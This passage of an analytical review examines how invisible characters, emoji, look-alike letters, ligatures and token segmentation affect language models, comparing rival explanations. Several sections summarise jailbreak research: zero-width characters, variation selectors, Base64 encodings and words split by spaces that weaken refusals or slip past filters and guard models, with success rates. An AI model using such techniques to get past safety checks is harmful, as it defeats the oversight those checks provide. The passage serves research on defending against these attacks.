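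All five models now have successors. In July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was speaking about prompt injection in general and gave no figure for invisible characters, so it is uncertain whether the preferences Graves found persist in newer models.

The two families also do not cover every invisible character. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) identified 130 code points that left no visible trace in a terminal, a text document or a CSV file, in a search that did not include variation selectors.

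### Tokens that a model has hardly seen

A model may have learned little about a character because the character's tokens were rare in its training data. This can happen because developers usually build the token list separately, from a smaller collection of text than the training data.

In the toy example built from "tea", "team", "steam" and "seat", "ea" appears as a separate token only in "seat". If the model's own training text did not contain "seat", the token "ea" would stay in the vocabulary but the model would never be trained on it.

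Real token lists contain many such leftovers, known as under-trained or "glitch" tokens. A famous one is SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username that became a single token in GPT-2's list. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a way to find these tokens automatically. The models they examined are now outdated, but later researchers have continued to use their method.

For each token, a model stores a row of numbers called an embedding, which it looks up when the token appears in the input. Training adjusts the rows of tokens that occur in the training data. Many training set-ups also shrink every row slightly at each step, so the row of a token that never occurs moves towards zero. Land and Bartolo therefore looked for such tokens by searching for rows with a small norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers.

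Some models use the same table to read tokens and to predict the next one. In these, every training step adjusts every row, and it pushes the tokens that are never the right answer in a common direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the rows of tokens that they knew to be unused, and measured how far the direction of each other row differed from this average:

distance = 1 − (x · u) / (‖x‖ ‖u‖)

Here x is the row of the token under test, u is the average unused row, x · u is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖x‖ and ‖u‖ are their norms. Suppose each row had only two numbers and u were (3, −4). The row (6, −8) points in the same direction as u, so its distance is 1 − 50/(10 × 5) = 0, and its token is probably under-trained. The row (4, 3) has a distance of 1 − 0/(5 × 5) = 1, which gives no reason to think its token is under-trained.

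The researchers then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its tokens. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. On OLMo, a model with public training data, the measurements closely followed how often each token had occurred in training. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens instead of the top 2% raised the number of failures only from 175 to 191. Across the models, the confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the list.

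Cohere's Command R models had more than 1,400 emoji tokens that the developers had added by hand but the models had never learned. The tokeniser never produced these tokens from ordinary text, so they did little direct harm. But they show that a model may have learned nothing about a token, even one that stands for a common emoji.

### Newer models and badly learned tokens

Recent models still have under-trained tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. On the six models from 2026, 11.9% to 18.4% of tokens failed at least one of these tests.

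This does not mean that the problem has grown since 2024, because the new definition is much broader. A model can know a word well and still miscount its letters. Across the ten models, 15 to 29% of the failing tokens failed only the counting test. (Tang and colleagues also name Claude Opus 5 as affected, but the post they cite, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes odd replies to an unfinished prompt and not to a particular token.)

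Tang and colleagues then replaced each failing token with other tokens that spelled the same text. Choosing the best replacement for each token separately repaired 85% of the failures on average. In one example, a model mistook "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, for a game about building forts. It gave a relevant answer when the same characters were split into different tokens.

The characters stayed the same, so the fault lay in how well the model had learned that token. Here the usual segmentation caused the failure and an unusual one fixed it, whereas Geh and colleagues found that unusual segmentations weakened refusals. The effect of breaking up a word therefore depends on how well the model has learned the whole token and its pieces.

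The repair also reduced unsafe replies. When Tang and colleagues inserted failing tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, the models gave unsafe replies to 23.4%. Replacing those tokens with different tokens for the same text lowered the share to 6.1%.

Seeing a token often in training can also be a problem. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports groups of ethically troubling tokens in Qwen2.5-1.5B that strongly affected the model's weights, which suggests that they occurred often in training.

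### The meaning of an emoji

Common emoji appear often enough for a model to learn what they mean. In a summary of their attack, Wei and colleagues say that emoji split words and add ambiguity, since a skull can signal a joke or real danger. An emoji inside a word does both at once, so its effect alone cannot show which matters. Ordinary classification tasks can separate these effects better, because the emoji can be placed next to whole words.

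Zhang (2025), in *Emoti-Attack*, changed the emotion labels that models from 2024 gave to text by placing emoji around it. The words stayed intact, so word splitting cannot explain the result. The meaning people see in the emoji may not explain it either, because Zhang chose emoji that matched the sentiment of the text. The models may have learned associations that a human reader would not expect.

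Earlier work on ChatGPT found weaker effects. In *Emojis Decoded* (2024), removing the emoji from tweets changed the sentiment label of some of them, but overall accuracy did not fall significantly, dropping to 69.6% for GPT-4 and 70.2% for GPT-3.5. Accuracy is an imprecise measure here because removing an emoji can also change a tweet's true sentiment. *Unlocking Cross-Lingual Sentiment Analysis through Emoji* (2024) used text from 32 countries and found that the sentiment ChatGPT read from the emoji alone matched that of the text 81% of the time.

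Whether emoji help or hurt a sarcasm classifier depends on the data. James, Christofilogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score*, trained three classifiers on a set of sarcastic and sincere messages, and all three scored above 0.97 out of 1. The researchers concluded that the emoji in this set are almost enough to show which messages are sarcastic. By contrast, *Impact of emoji exclusion on the performance of Arabic sarcasm detection models* (2024) found that most classifiers did better once the emoji were removed.

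An emoji does not have one fixed meaning. James and colleagues compared 16,575 English tweets with a published list of emoji sentiment ratings. Emoji that people used for a narrow range of topics tended to have more divided ratings, with a moderate correlation of 0.36. How a model interprets such an emoji could depend heavily on which uses appeared in its training data.

There is some evidence that meaning matters for safety too. Wei and colleagues found that open guard models reacted to almost any emoji, whereas most commercial models reacted according to what the emoji meant. Broken words may therefore explain most of the effect on the guard models, and meaning may explain more of it on the commercial ones. *When Smiley Turns Hostile* (Cui, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports that emoji can weaken safety behaviour in seven models, and links this to emoji-related material in the pre-training data.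 That link is a correlation, so it does not establish that the material caused the behaviour.

### Whether the tokeniser explains the differences

Graves's results could instead be explained by differences between the companies' tokenisers. One tokeniser might give each zero-width character its own token but merge Tags into longer pieces, while another might do the opposite. The models would then differ because they receive different tokens, regardless of what they had learned about the characters. Graves suggests this explanation but did not inspect the tokenisers.

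Part of the check is possible for OpenAI's models, because the model card for its open *gpt oss* models describes a public tokeniser that extends the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini. Anthropic has been less open. In 2024, Land and Bartolo found limited documentation of its tokenisers, and the one available for Claude 2 did not accurately represent Claude 3.

Comparing models that share a tokeniser gives a better idea of what training contributes. Pythia-6.7B and OLMo-7B are similar in size and use nearly the same token list. Pythia's developers trained it on the text used to build that list, while OLMo's developers used different data. Land and Bartolo confirmed 14 under-trained tokens in Pythia and more than 170 in OLMo, so the two models had learned very different amounts about some tokens.

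The newer results are consistent with this, though they isolate the effect of exposure less well. Tang and colleagues found that 17.2% of tokens failed on Llama-3.1-8B and 12.4% on Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same token list. For Google's Gemma 4, the rates were 18.4% on the smaller model and 13.8% on the larger. The tokeniser cannot explain these differences, but they may reflect model size more than how often each token appeared in training.

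The tokeniser also affects how many tokens are under-trained. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two one-billion-parameter Llama models whose token lists shared the first 90%. The last 10% came from ordinary BPE in one list and included tokens that span several words in the other. The model with the multi-word tokens had far fewer under-trained tokens.

The objection therefore weakens Graves's results as evidence about training, but not as a warning against generalising from one character to another. If the tokeniser is responsible, models with the same token list should respond to the same invisible characters, whereas they may not if training is responsible. Graves proposes testing open models next. Comparing two that have the same tokeniser but different training data would distinguish between the explanations.

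## The view that the fault lies in programs reading the same text differently

A message often passes through several programs before a language model answers it. A screen displays it to a person, a filter may check it for spam or abuse, and the model's tokeniser splits it into tokens. Each starts from the same stored code points but produces something different.

On this view, unusual characters do harm when programs read the same text differently. Splitting a word into unfamiliar tokens can cause this. Programs also differ in whether they delete invisible characters, normalise the text, convert capitals to lowercase, or apply characters that reverse the display order. Emoji, look-alike letters and invisible characters would then be examples of the same problem. Better training of the model would not remove it, because the filter could still have checked a different text from the one the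 model received.

Security engineers worried about programs reading the same text differently long before language models. The Unicode Consortium described the danger for ordinary software in an early version of *Unicode Security Considerations*, a report it has not maintained since 2014. It warned of components that treat two texts as identical when the filter in front of them flags only one as unsafe.

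### Three readings of one string

The idea can be stated precisely. For a stored string s, let

- D(s) be what the screen displays,
- F(s) be what the filter reads, after any clean-up of its own, and
- M(s) be what the model reads, after its own clean-up and tokenisation.

One of these results is a picture and the others may be numbers from two different token lists, so we cannot compare them directly. Instead, we compare how each function treats a pair of strings, s and t.

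| Disagreement | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Screen and model | D(s) = D(t) but M(s) ≠ M(t) | Two texts look the same to a person, but the model may answer them differently |
| Filter and model | M(s) = M(t) but F(s) ≠ F(t) | The filter may stop one text and pass the other, although the model receives the same input from both |

A filter is only reliable if it gives the same verdict on every pair of strings that the model reads alike.

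However, exact equality is too strict a test for many language models. A byte-level tokeniser that does not normalise text produces different tokens for any two different strings, so M(s) = M(t) never holds when s and t differ. On this view, two inputs must then count as the same if the model responds to them similarly. That similarity has to be measured, and researchers could reasonably disagree about how similar the responses must be.

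### A ligature in an email

Suppose a town council uses one program to send every email containing the word "fine" to its parking office, and an AI assistant to summarise the emails. The sorting program, which acts as the filter, does not normalise text. The assistant applies NFKC, the form of normalisation that removes differences in presentation.

One resident types "fine" as four letters. Another copies it from a document that stores the first two letters as the ligature U+FB01.

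| | Four plain letters | With the ligature |
|---|---|---|
| Stored bytes | 66 69 6E 65 | EF AC 81 6E 65 |
| Screen | fine | ﬁne |
| Sorting program (no normalisation) | f·i·n·e, a match | ﬁ·n·e, no match |
| Assistant (NFKC) | f·i·n·e | f·i·n·e |

The two words look the same in many fonts, and the assistant receives the same four letters from both. The sorting program matches only the first word, so the second resident's email never reaches the parking office, even though the assistant's summary of that email would mention a fine.

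Moving the NFKC step from the assistant to the sorting program would get both emails to the right office. The assistant would then receive different tokens for the two spellings, and the effect would depend on what it had learned about the ligature.

Applying NFKC in both programs would make them read the text the same way, but their reading would not always match what a person sees on the screen. The Unicode Consortium lists ¼ among the characters that compatibility normalisation splits, in this case into a 1, a slash and a 4. Both programs would therefore read 1¼ cups of flour in a recipe as 11/4, or two and three-quarter cups, while the cook sees one and a quarter.

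Such differences between programs are easy to create. Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, the documentation for a widely used tokeniser library, illustrates one setting with the word "ﬁne", in which "ﬁ" is a single character, and lists another that removes control characters. SentencePiece offers five ready-made rules. The default is a version of NFKC that also handles spaces differently, two others also lowercase most capitals, and one leaves the text unchanged. Two developers using the same library can therefore build programs that read the same email differently.

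### The *Bad Characters* experiments

The first studies of mismatches between what a screen shows and what a model reads used systems that are now outdated. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) replaced letters with similar-looking characters. This made the best models of the time perform substantially worse but affected human readers mildly or not at all.

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, limited themselves to changes that an ordinary reader would not notice. They tested four kinds:

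| Change | What the screen shows | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | The original text | An extra character, which may split a word |
| Look-alike character | The original text, or very nearly | A different letter |
| Reordering | The original order | The stored order, with the direction-changing characters |
| Deletion | The original text | An added character and the backspace that removes it from view |

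For a text of n characters, the reordering method in *Bad Characters* produces 2^(n−1) different stored strings that look the same, or 524,288 for a text of 20 characters. A filter that looks for particular stored strings could not feasibly list them all.

The researchers tested five open models and three commercial services. Three of these eight systems translated text (Facebook's Fairseq model, Google Translate and Microsoft Azure). The others detected toxic comments, judged whether one sentence followed from another, picked out names, or labelled emotions. Software chose the changes, up to five per text, using only each system's outputs. One change significantly reduced performance, and three made most of the models practically useless.

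Boucher and colleagues illustrate this with a harmless sentence, "And I think about my father", which the Fairseq model translated into French. They scored the results with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a reference translation.

| Invisible characters | BLEU | Meaning of the French output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father |
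| 1 | 19.3 | And I think it is the end of the road for my father |
| 2 | 12.4 | And I think that worry about my body fat worries her |
| 3 | 1.9 | One person's soul must not be confused with another's |
| 4 | 1.9 | Mostly the word "parent", repeated |
| 5 | 0.9 | Mostly the word "and", repeated |

The odd translations show roughly what went wrong. The single invisible character split "about" into "a" and "bout", and *bout* is French for "end". When two were inserted, one split "father" into "fat" and "her". The screen showed a whole word where the model processed a broken one, so this example fits the first view just as well.

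The researchers tried to make each classification model give a label of their choice. With five changes, they succeeded in up to 80.0% of attempts on the model that compared sentences, 79.2% on the emotion model and 90.2% on the model that picked out names. These rates overstate the effect of the changes. The sentence model had three labels and the researchers tried for each in turn, so about a third of the attempts would have succeeded with no changes. For the model that picked out names, a single token with the chosen label counted as a success. When the attacking software did not have access to the sentence model's probabilities, the success rate was still 79.6%.

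The failed attacks are good evidence for the view. Invisible characters had no effect on the emotion model, the names model or IBM's toxic comment detector. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these models' tokenisers ignored the characters, or that the training data had contained them. If the tokenisers dropped them, both M(s) and D(s) were the same with and without the invisible characters. The two readings would then have matched, and the view predicts that the attack fails in that case. The other three kinds of change still worked on the same models.

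Another result in *Bad Characters* counts against this view. On the sentence model, ten hidden changes did about as much damage as five older methods that changed the text visibly. Hiding a change helps an attacker avoid notice, but it doesn't seem to make the model fail.

The size of these losses is also a poor guide to how much current models would lose. The 2021 systems often turned a character missing from their vocabulary into an "unknown" token, which byte-level tokenisers never do, and recent, larger models were trained on far larger amounts of messy text.

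### Search engines, text messages and the clipboard

Search engines and fact-checking systems can also read text differently from how it appears on screen. In 2021, a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results. When Boucher and colleagues added invisible characters to the phrase, the search returned none. They then reported the problem to Google. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later used unusual encodings to influence the results of Google, Bing and an open-source search engine. In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) made hidden changes to the evidence that automated fact-checking systems relied on, aiming to make it harder for the systems to use but still readable to people.

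Whether an attack works also depends on how the text is sent, because programs along the way may alter it. Deletion attacks are hard to carry out by copy and paste, since most systems do not copy the deleted characters to the clipboard. Invisible and look-alike characters are more likely to arrive unchanged. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters, found that both remained intact when sent as text messages and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

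### Systems that read text as an image

If the trouble comes from a gap between the screen and the model, an obvious answer is to give the model what the screen shows. Software can draw the text as an image and pass the image to a text-recognition program, which turns it back into clean characters. The model's input then depends on the stored string only through its appearance:

M(s) = m(D(s))

Here m stands for everything that happens after the text is drawn. If two strings s and t look exactly alike, then D(s) = D(t) and so M(s) = M(t), which means that an invisible change can no longer have any effect.

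Boucher and colleagues tested this defense on the 500 sentences they had used to attack the Fairseq model. It stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack and most of the look-alike ones. The recognition program occasionally misread ordinary text, which lowered the BLEU score on that text by 6.2%.

Two years later, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, attacked such systems with combining accents. These are visible, so they change the image, but people can usually read past them. The researchers added up to five accents per text, again letting software choose them, and made 500 examples for each number of accents. They tested three ways of avoiding an ordinary tokeniser's view of the text:

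| System | Measure (0 to 100) | No added accents | Five accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition, then translation | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| Translation directly from an image | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Question answering from code points | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

chrF measures the overlap in short runs of characters between a translation and a reference, and F1 measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one. The recognition program was at fault in the first system. Its output normally matched the input, but with five accents it differed by an average of 12 single-character edits.

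People had much less trouble. The researchers paid 200 people to take a survey and kept the answers of 194. When asked to retype accented sentences in plain letters, between 93.3% and 97.9% did so correctly, depending on the sentence. Most errors were swaps of similar words, such as "tube" for "tub".

The question-answering system in the last row used CANINE, a Google model that takes in code points directly, without a list of multi-letter tokens. It lost the largest share of its score, although different tasks and measures make the rows hard to compare. A broken-up token cannot explain its failure, because it had no such tokens to break. Removing the tokeniser gets rid of one source of disagreement and leaves others in place. (All of these systems are several years old, so the figures don't show how well a current model without a tokeniser would cope.)

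The accents also reveal a gap in the account with three functions. D(s) stands for the picture on the screen, but a person still has to interpret that picture, and a model that reads the same picture as an image may interpret it differently. Adding a fourth function for what a person understands would cover this, but it would make the view so broad that any mistake a model makes on readable text, even one caused by an ordinary misspelling, would count as a disagreement between readers. The view explains most when both readers are programs whose rules an engineer can look up.

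### A filter and a model with different tokenisers

Two programs can read the same characters differently because they use different tokenisers. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) found that text classifiers with Unigram tokenisers resisted a change to the text that misled classifiers with BPE or WordPiece tokenisers, though the paper also mentions a different change aimed at Unigram. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) observes that a text filter and the image generator behind it typically use different tokenisers and can read the same word differently.

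Both results resemble the situation the Unicode Consortium warned about, in which a gatekeeper and a later program read the same text differently. But neither isolates the effect of the tokeniser, because the programs also differed in design, training data and purpose. A filter trained to judge risk might disagree with an image generator even if both received the same tokens.

### Failures inside a single model

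Li and colleagues' work on broken words is hard to reconcile with this view, because they tested one model at a time with no filter in front of it, and the added spaces were visible on the screen. Geh and colleagues' experiment is even harder to reconcile with it, because they varied only the tokens, so any display or filter would have received the same text throughout.

The user cannot be the missing second reader in Li and colleagues' experiments, because nobody there was misled about what the text said. In the translation attacks, by contrast, someone could see an ordinary sentence and receive a wrong translation without knowing why.

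A defender of the view could reply that the same mismatch can occur within a single safety-trained model. The model interprets a request using general language ability from pre-training, while its safety training determines whether it refuses. If a word is broken up, the model might still understand the request but fail to refuse it, much as a language model can understand text that a separate filter misses.

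There is some evidence for this. Models learn to refuse mostly in tuning rather than pre-training, so refusal and understanding have largely separate origins. Li and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's internal state, which suggests that it is partly separate from understanding. The best evidence is that Qwen-3-4B refused more reliably when it could reason in writing first. The model therefore had the information it needed to refuse, but did not always refuse without the written reasoning.

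Li and colleagues found similar evidence in a pilot experiment, where they trained models on the less harmful of two answers to each prompt. Many of these answers partly answered a harmful request instead of refusing it. The trained models refused only 8 to 17% of harmful prompts, but inserted spaces flipped their first-token preference less often, on 25 to 55% of prompts compared with 78 to 92% before training. Li and colleagues interpret this to mean that training partly repaired how the models represented broken text while weakening their refusals. If so, representation and refusal can change independently, as the reply requires.

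But the comparison with two programs fails because a filter and a model can each process the stored string from the beginning with different rules, while the two supposed readings inside one model start from the same tokens and share most of the same layers. When Li and colleagues restored the clean internal state one layer at a time, no single layer of Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B closed more than about a quarter of the gap in refusal score. They conclude that in these models the damage enters with the tokens and spreads through every layer. That looks more like one damaged reading than two separate ones, and the damaged reading may be good enough to produce an answer but too poor to trigger a refusal.

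The models also often failed to identify the broken words, and in those cases neither reader would have understood them. Where the model did understand the word but failed to refuse, the reply still needs a reason for the failure. The obvious one is that safety training covered fewer forms of the word than pre-training did, which restates the first view's explanation.

The reply therefore fairly describes some failures, but it does not make the third view a separate explanation of them. The difference affects how a failure can be fixed. When two programs disagree because only one applies NFKC, an engineer can find the rule and change it, but there is no such rule to correct when a model understands a word and does not refuse.

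Li and colleagues measured understanding and refusal separately, so their figures cannot show how often a model fully understands a request but fails to refuse it. A better test would measure both on the same requests, by asking the model what each broken word means and then checking whether it refuses.

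## Whether other Unicode characters act as emoji do

Unicode reserves some code points for private use and gives them no meaning, so a company can use one for its logo in its own fonts. Nobody seems to have published a separate figure for how these characters affect a model's refusals. This makes them a convenient case for stating what the three explanations predict before any result is known.

Suppose that a private-use character stands inside the key word of a harmful request, or just beside it.

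| Explanation | Inside the key word | Beside the key word | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken-up words | Refusal weakens as much as with a space in the same place | Little effect | Mostly follow the tokeniser |
| What the model has learned about the character | Large or small, depending on the training data | Could be as large as inside the word | Remain between models with the same tokeniser |
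| Programs reading the text differently | Matters if one program keeps the character and another deletes it | Same as inside the word | Follow the software around the model |

The last explanation doesn't imply a definite result for a single model with no filter in front of it, so experiments on open models mostly test the other two. The results so far are mixed. Wei and colleagues found that other separators also lowered detection on the one guard model they tried, as the word-breaking explanation implies, but Graves found that models responded differently to two families of invisible characters.

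### Four families of change on seven open models

Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, ran one of the broadest tests. It began with ten prompts that a safe model should refuse, on subjects such as hate speech and violations of privacy. Software altered them in 15 ways, in four families:

- **Control characters:** zero-width characters, direction controls, tag characters and private-use characters.
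- **Look-alikes:** letters from other scripts, mixtures of scripts, mathematical letters, and full-width letters, which are wide forms made to line up with Chinese and Japanese characters.
- **Structural changes:** reordered letters, words broken by spaces or punctuation, and unusual kinds of space.
- **Encodings:** the whole request rewritten in Base64, hexadecimal or a simple cipher, or with digits in place of some letters.

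Sarabamoun created up to five versions of each prompt for each kind of change and reports more than 2,800 attempts. An attempt counted as successful if the reply broke the model's safety rules or followed the attacker's instruction despite them. Sarabamoun classified replies with a program that mainly searched for keywords, and a person checked the ambiguous cases. The models are from 2025, except Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, which are older.

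| Model | Control characters | Look-alikes | Structural changes | Encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 52% | 42% | 44% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 92% | 84% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 84% | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 28% | 26% | 66% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 82% | 86% | 86% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 56% | 56% | 72% | 72% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 4% | 10% | 32% | 28% |
| Average | 54.6% | 56.0% | 64.9% | 66.0% |

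Attacks succeeded in 54.2% of attempts with zero-width characters, 52.8% with direction controls and 58.7% with letters from other scripts. There are no separate figures for tag characters or private-use characters.

Sarabamoun doesn't report how often the models answered the unaltered prompts, so it is unclear how much the special characters contributed to these apparently high rates. The omission matters a good deal for Mistral 7B, because a version of that model complied with 48 of 100 harmful plain-text requests when Li and colleagues tested it.

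Keyword judging may also have inflated the rates. A small model that cannot decode Base64 might reply with confused text, which the judge could count as compliance because it contains no words of refusal. This may account for some of Phi-3's 94%.

The missing baseline is the same for every family on a given model, so comparisons within a row are safer than the rates themselves. The rates for control characters and look-alikes differed by at most 16 percentage points on every model, while the rate for control characters ranged from 4% to 84% across models. The word-breaking view would explain the similarity, since both families can break up words. But the two rates would also be similar if the model would have answered most of the successful requests anyway.

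The row for gpt-oss is the most informative because its low success rates make a high baseline unlikely. Structural changes succeeded eight times as often as control characters on that model. Many structural changes cut or scramble words, while a control character may do so only if it lands inside a word.

The study's numbers call for some caution. All 28 rates for single models are even whole percentages, as they would be if each came from 50 attempts. That would make 1,400 attempts, half the reported total. Sarabamoun also gives reordered letters as the most effective structural change, at 64.9%, and puts the structural changes as a group between 45% and 65%. But the table gives 64.9% as the average for all structural changes, which is impossible if the others did clearly worse and were included in the average.

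Sarabamoun also measured whether attempts that succeeded on one model tended to succeed on the others. The average correlation between models was 0.43 overall, 0.72 for encodings and 0.28 for structural changes. Whether a broken or scrambled prompt worked therefore depended heavily on the model. The word-breaking view can explain this only if the models' tokenisers differ enough.

### Unicode characters compared with spaces

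Only Li and colleagues have directly compared the effects of Unicode changes and spaces on refusals. They applied eight kinds of Unicode change to requests to Qwen-3-4B and measured how far each moved the gap in refusal score. The Unicode changes moved it by 0.48 points on average, compared with 1.07 for spaces inside words.

All eight changes altered the tokens the model received. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to where the new tokens fell. A space inside a key word split it, while the Unicode characters mostly left the word whole and added tokens beside it.

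If any change of tokens were enough to weaken refusal, the Unicode characters and the spaces should have had about the same effect, so the result counts against that claim. The result is compatible with the narrower claim that a character weakens refusal when it splits a key word, but does not test that claim, because none of the Unicode changes is described as splitting a key word.

The average Unicode change moved the gap by less than the one point that Li and colleagues treat as meaningful, and the average space moved it by barely more than that. These averages ignore direction. Two changes that moved the gap by +0.5 and −0.5 would average 0.5, although one made refusal more likely and the other less likely.

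A test on one model cannot answer the question, because another model may have a different tokeniser and may have learned different things about the same characters. Li and colleagues' other experiments gave quite different results on different models. The researchers also do not name the eight changes or report a result for each, so a strong effect from one character could be hidden among weak effects from the others.

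The comparison varied both the character and whether it split the word. A Unicode character might have had less effect because it left the word whole, as Li and colleagues think, or because Qwen-3-4B had learned to ignore it. Testing the same character inside a word and beside it would distinguish these explanations.

In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that invisible variation selectors can weaken refusals in four open models from 2023 and 2024 without splitting any word. This suggests that added tokens can weaken refusals by themselves, at least on those older models.

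### Different characters in the same positions

An experiment on school mathematics comes closer to varying only the character. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop exam candidates from pasting questions into a chatbot. They put an invisible variation selector after every character of a question. The question still looked normal on screen but was hard for a model to read.

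They also fed models the original text with every character as a separate token and nothing added. Comparing the two treatments separates the damage from broken words from the damage done by the extra characters. On GSM8K, a public set of mathematics word problems, Qwen3-30B scored as follows without reasoning in writing first:

| Input | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 94.1% |
| Every character a separate token, nothing added | 91.4% |
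| One random variation selector after every character | 43.4% |

Breaking up every word lowered performance by 2.7 points, and adding the selectors lowered it by another 48. For this task, the selectors did far more harm than the broken words, which is almost the opposite of Li and colleagues' explanation for refusals.

The two results may still be compatible, because the amount of added text differed so much. Zhuo and colleagues count each selector as one token, but when Gao and colleagues checked six other tokenisers, over 90% of the selectors took three or four tokens. If a selector takes four, a letter followed by a selector gives the model one useful token in five. A few characters beside a key word would be much easier to ignore. Solving a problem also requires the model to read the whole question correctly, whereas a refusal may depend on one word.

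Zhuo and colleagues then changed the inserted character and kept the positions the same. Asterisks after every character did about as much damage as selectors drawn at random from all 256, and much more than one selector repeated throughout. Repeating an asterisk is as regular as repeating a single selector, and both break up every word, so word-breaking does not explain why the asterisks did more damage. The difference might come from what the model has learned about asterisks, which often stand for multiplication in mathematics.

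Varying the selector also lowered accuracy. In a heavier version of the test, Qwen3-30B got 67.1% right when the selector was always the same and 2.2% when it came from the full set. One repeated character may be easier for a model to ignore than many different ones.

The letter A had the most surprising effect. With one A after every character, accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than with two As. Zhuo and colleagues found that the tokeniser often merged the added A with a neighbouring letter, producing tokens that combined the original text with the noise. When they forced every character into its own token, the anomaly disappeared. In this case the character mattered because of how the tokeniser handled it, which supports an explanation based on segmentation.

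The same insertion also affected models very differently. With one selector after every character, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 82.2% on DeepSeek-Chat, from 94.8% to 66.3% on Qwen3-235B without written reasoning, and from 93.6% to 10.0% on Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024. Llama could still handle words split into single-character tokens, scoring 88.3% when nothing was added, so its difficulty was with the added selectors. Differences in training could explain why the results varied so much, but the three models also differ in size and tokeniser.

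### Models that differ only in their tokeniser

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models to separate the effect of the tokeniser from that of training. Each model used a different existing tokeniser, but all had about one billion parameters and the same design, data sources and number of training tokens. Tokens that appeared in several vocabularies started with the same embeddings.

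The researchers gave these models easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, and then altered the text. They measured the relative loss:

loss = (accuracy on original text − accuracy on altered text) / accuracy on original text

A fall from 95% to 57%, for example, is a loss of 0.40. The results for the character ranges and a few comparisons were:

| Change | Average loss | Lowest and highest loss |
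|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters in English | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.28 |
| Zero-width characters in Farsi | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.38 |
| Zero-width characters in Chinese | −0.01 | −0.14 to 0.13 |
| Emoji in place of English words | 0.24 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Accents added to English letters | 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Full-width letters | 0.57 | 0.07 to 0.73 |
| Double-struck mathematical letters | 0.63 | 0.12 to 0.81 |
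| Spaced-out English text | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.72 |
| Hyphenated English text | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.76 |

Spaces and hyphens produced almost the same loss, as the word-breaking view predicts. However, the questions had four possible answers, so a model that fell from 95% to guessing would score 25%, a relative loss of 0.74. The accented, spaced, hyphenated and mathematical versions all came close to that limit. Even quite different characters would produce similar losses there, so smaller changes would make a better comparison.

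ByT5's results count against the view that these attacks work by breaking words into smaller tokens. ByT5 represents all text as single bytes, so it has no multi-letter tokens to break up, yet it lost 0.54 on full-width letters and 0.69 on spaced text. Unfamiliar or longer sequences must have caused those losses.

The effect of full-width letters also depends on the tokeniser. XGLM's tokeniser applies NFKC, which turns them into ordinary letters, and XGLM lost only 0.07, while the other 13 models lost between 0.51 and 0.73. NFKC doesn't remove accents, and XGLM's advantage disappeared on accented English text, where it lost 0.63.

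Zero-width characters had little average effect in Chinese but a clear one in Farsi. Farsi spelling regularly uses the zero-width non-joiner, which controls how letters connect, so adding or removing one can change a word. XGLM's tokeniser removes or replaces zero-width characters, but XGLM still lost 0.19, slightly more than two models whose tokenisers kept them, possibly because removing the characters can itself change words.

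The emoji test replaced a whole word, for example "Japan" with the Japanese flag, so it measured understanding of emoji, not the effect of splitting a word. Aya's tokeniser has a single token for that flag, and its model had the smallest performance loss, 0.11. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that good emoji coverage in the token list improves performance. But GPT-2's model lost more than BLOOM's (0.26 against 0.20), even though GPT-2's tokeniser splits the flag into two meaningful parts and BLOOM's falls back on bytes.

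These scores are fairly noisy. The English set has 1,180 examples of 42 kinds of change, an average of 28 each, so one answer can move a score by about 0.04. Differences between two tokenisers on a single range may reflect only a few questions.

Altıntaş and colleagues argue that the tokeniser matters more than size or training. On styled Unicode text, enlarging one of their models from 300 million to 7 billion parameters made almost no difference, with losses of 0.57 and 0.60. But finished models had smaller losses, at 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and 0.34 for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.57 for each of the small research models with the corresponding tokenisers. The finished models were trained on far more text, so some of the improvement probably came from learning about more characters.

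These results don't measure refusal, and the 14 models had no safety training. A model that misreads a question about France may still recognise a dangerous request, or the reverse.

### The evidence for each range

NFKC changes few of the ranges. For example, it leaves zero-width and direction-changing characters in place. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) removes these and other invisible formatting characters in a separate step.

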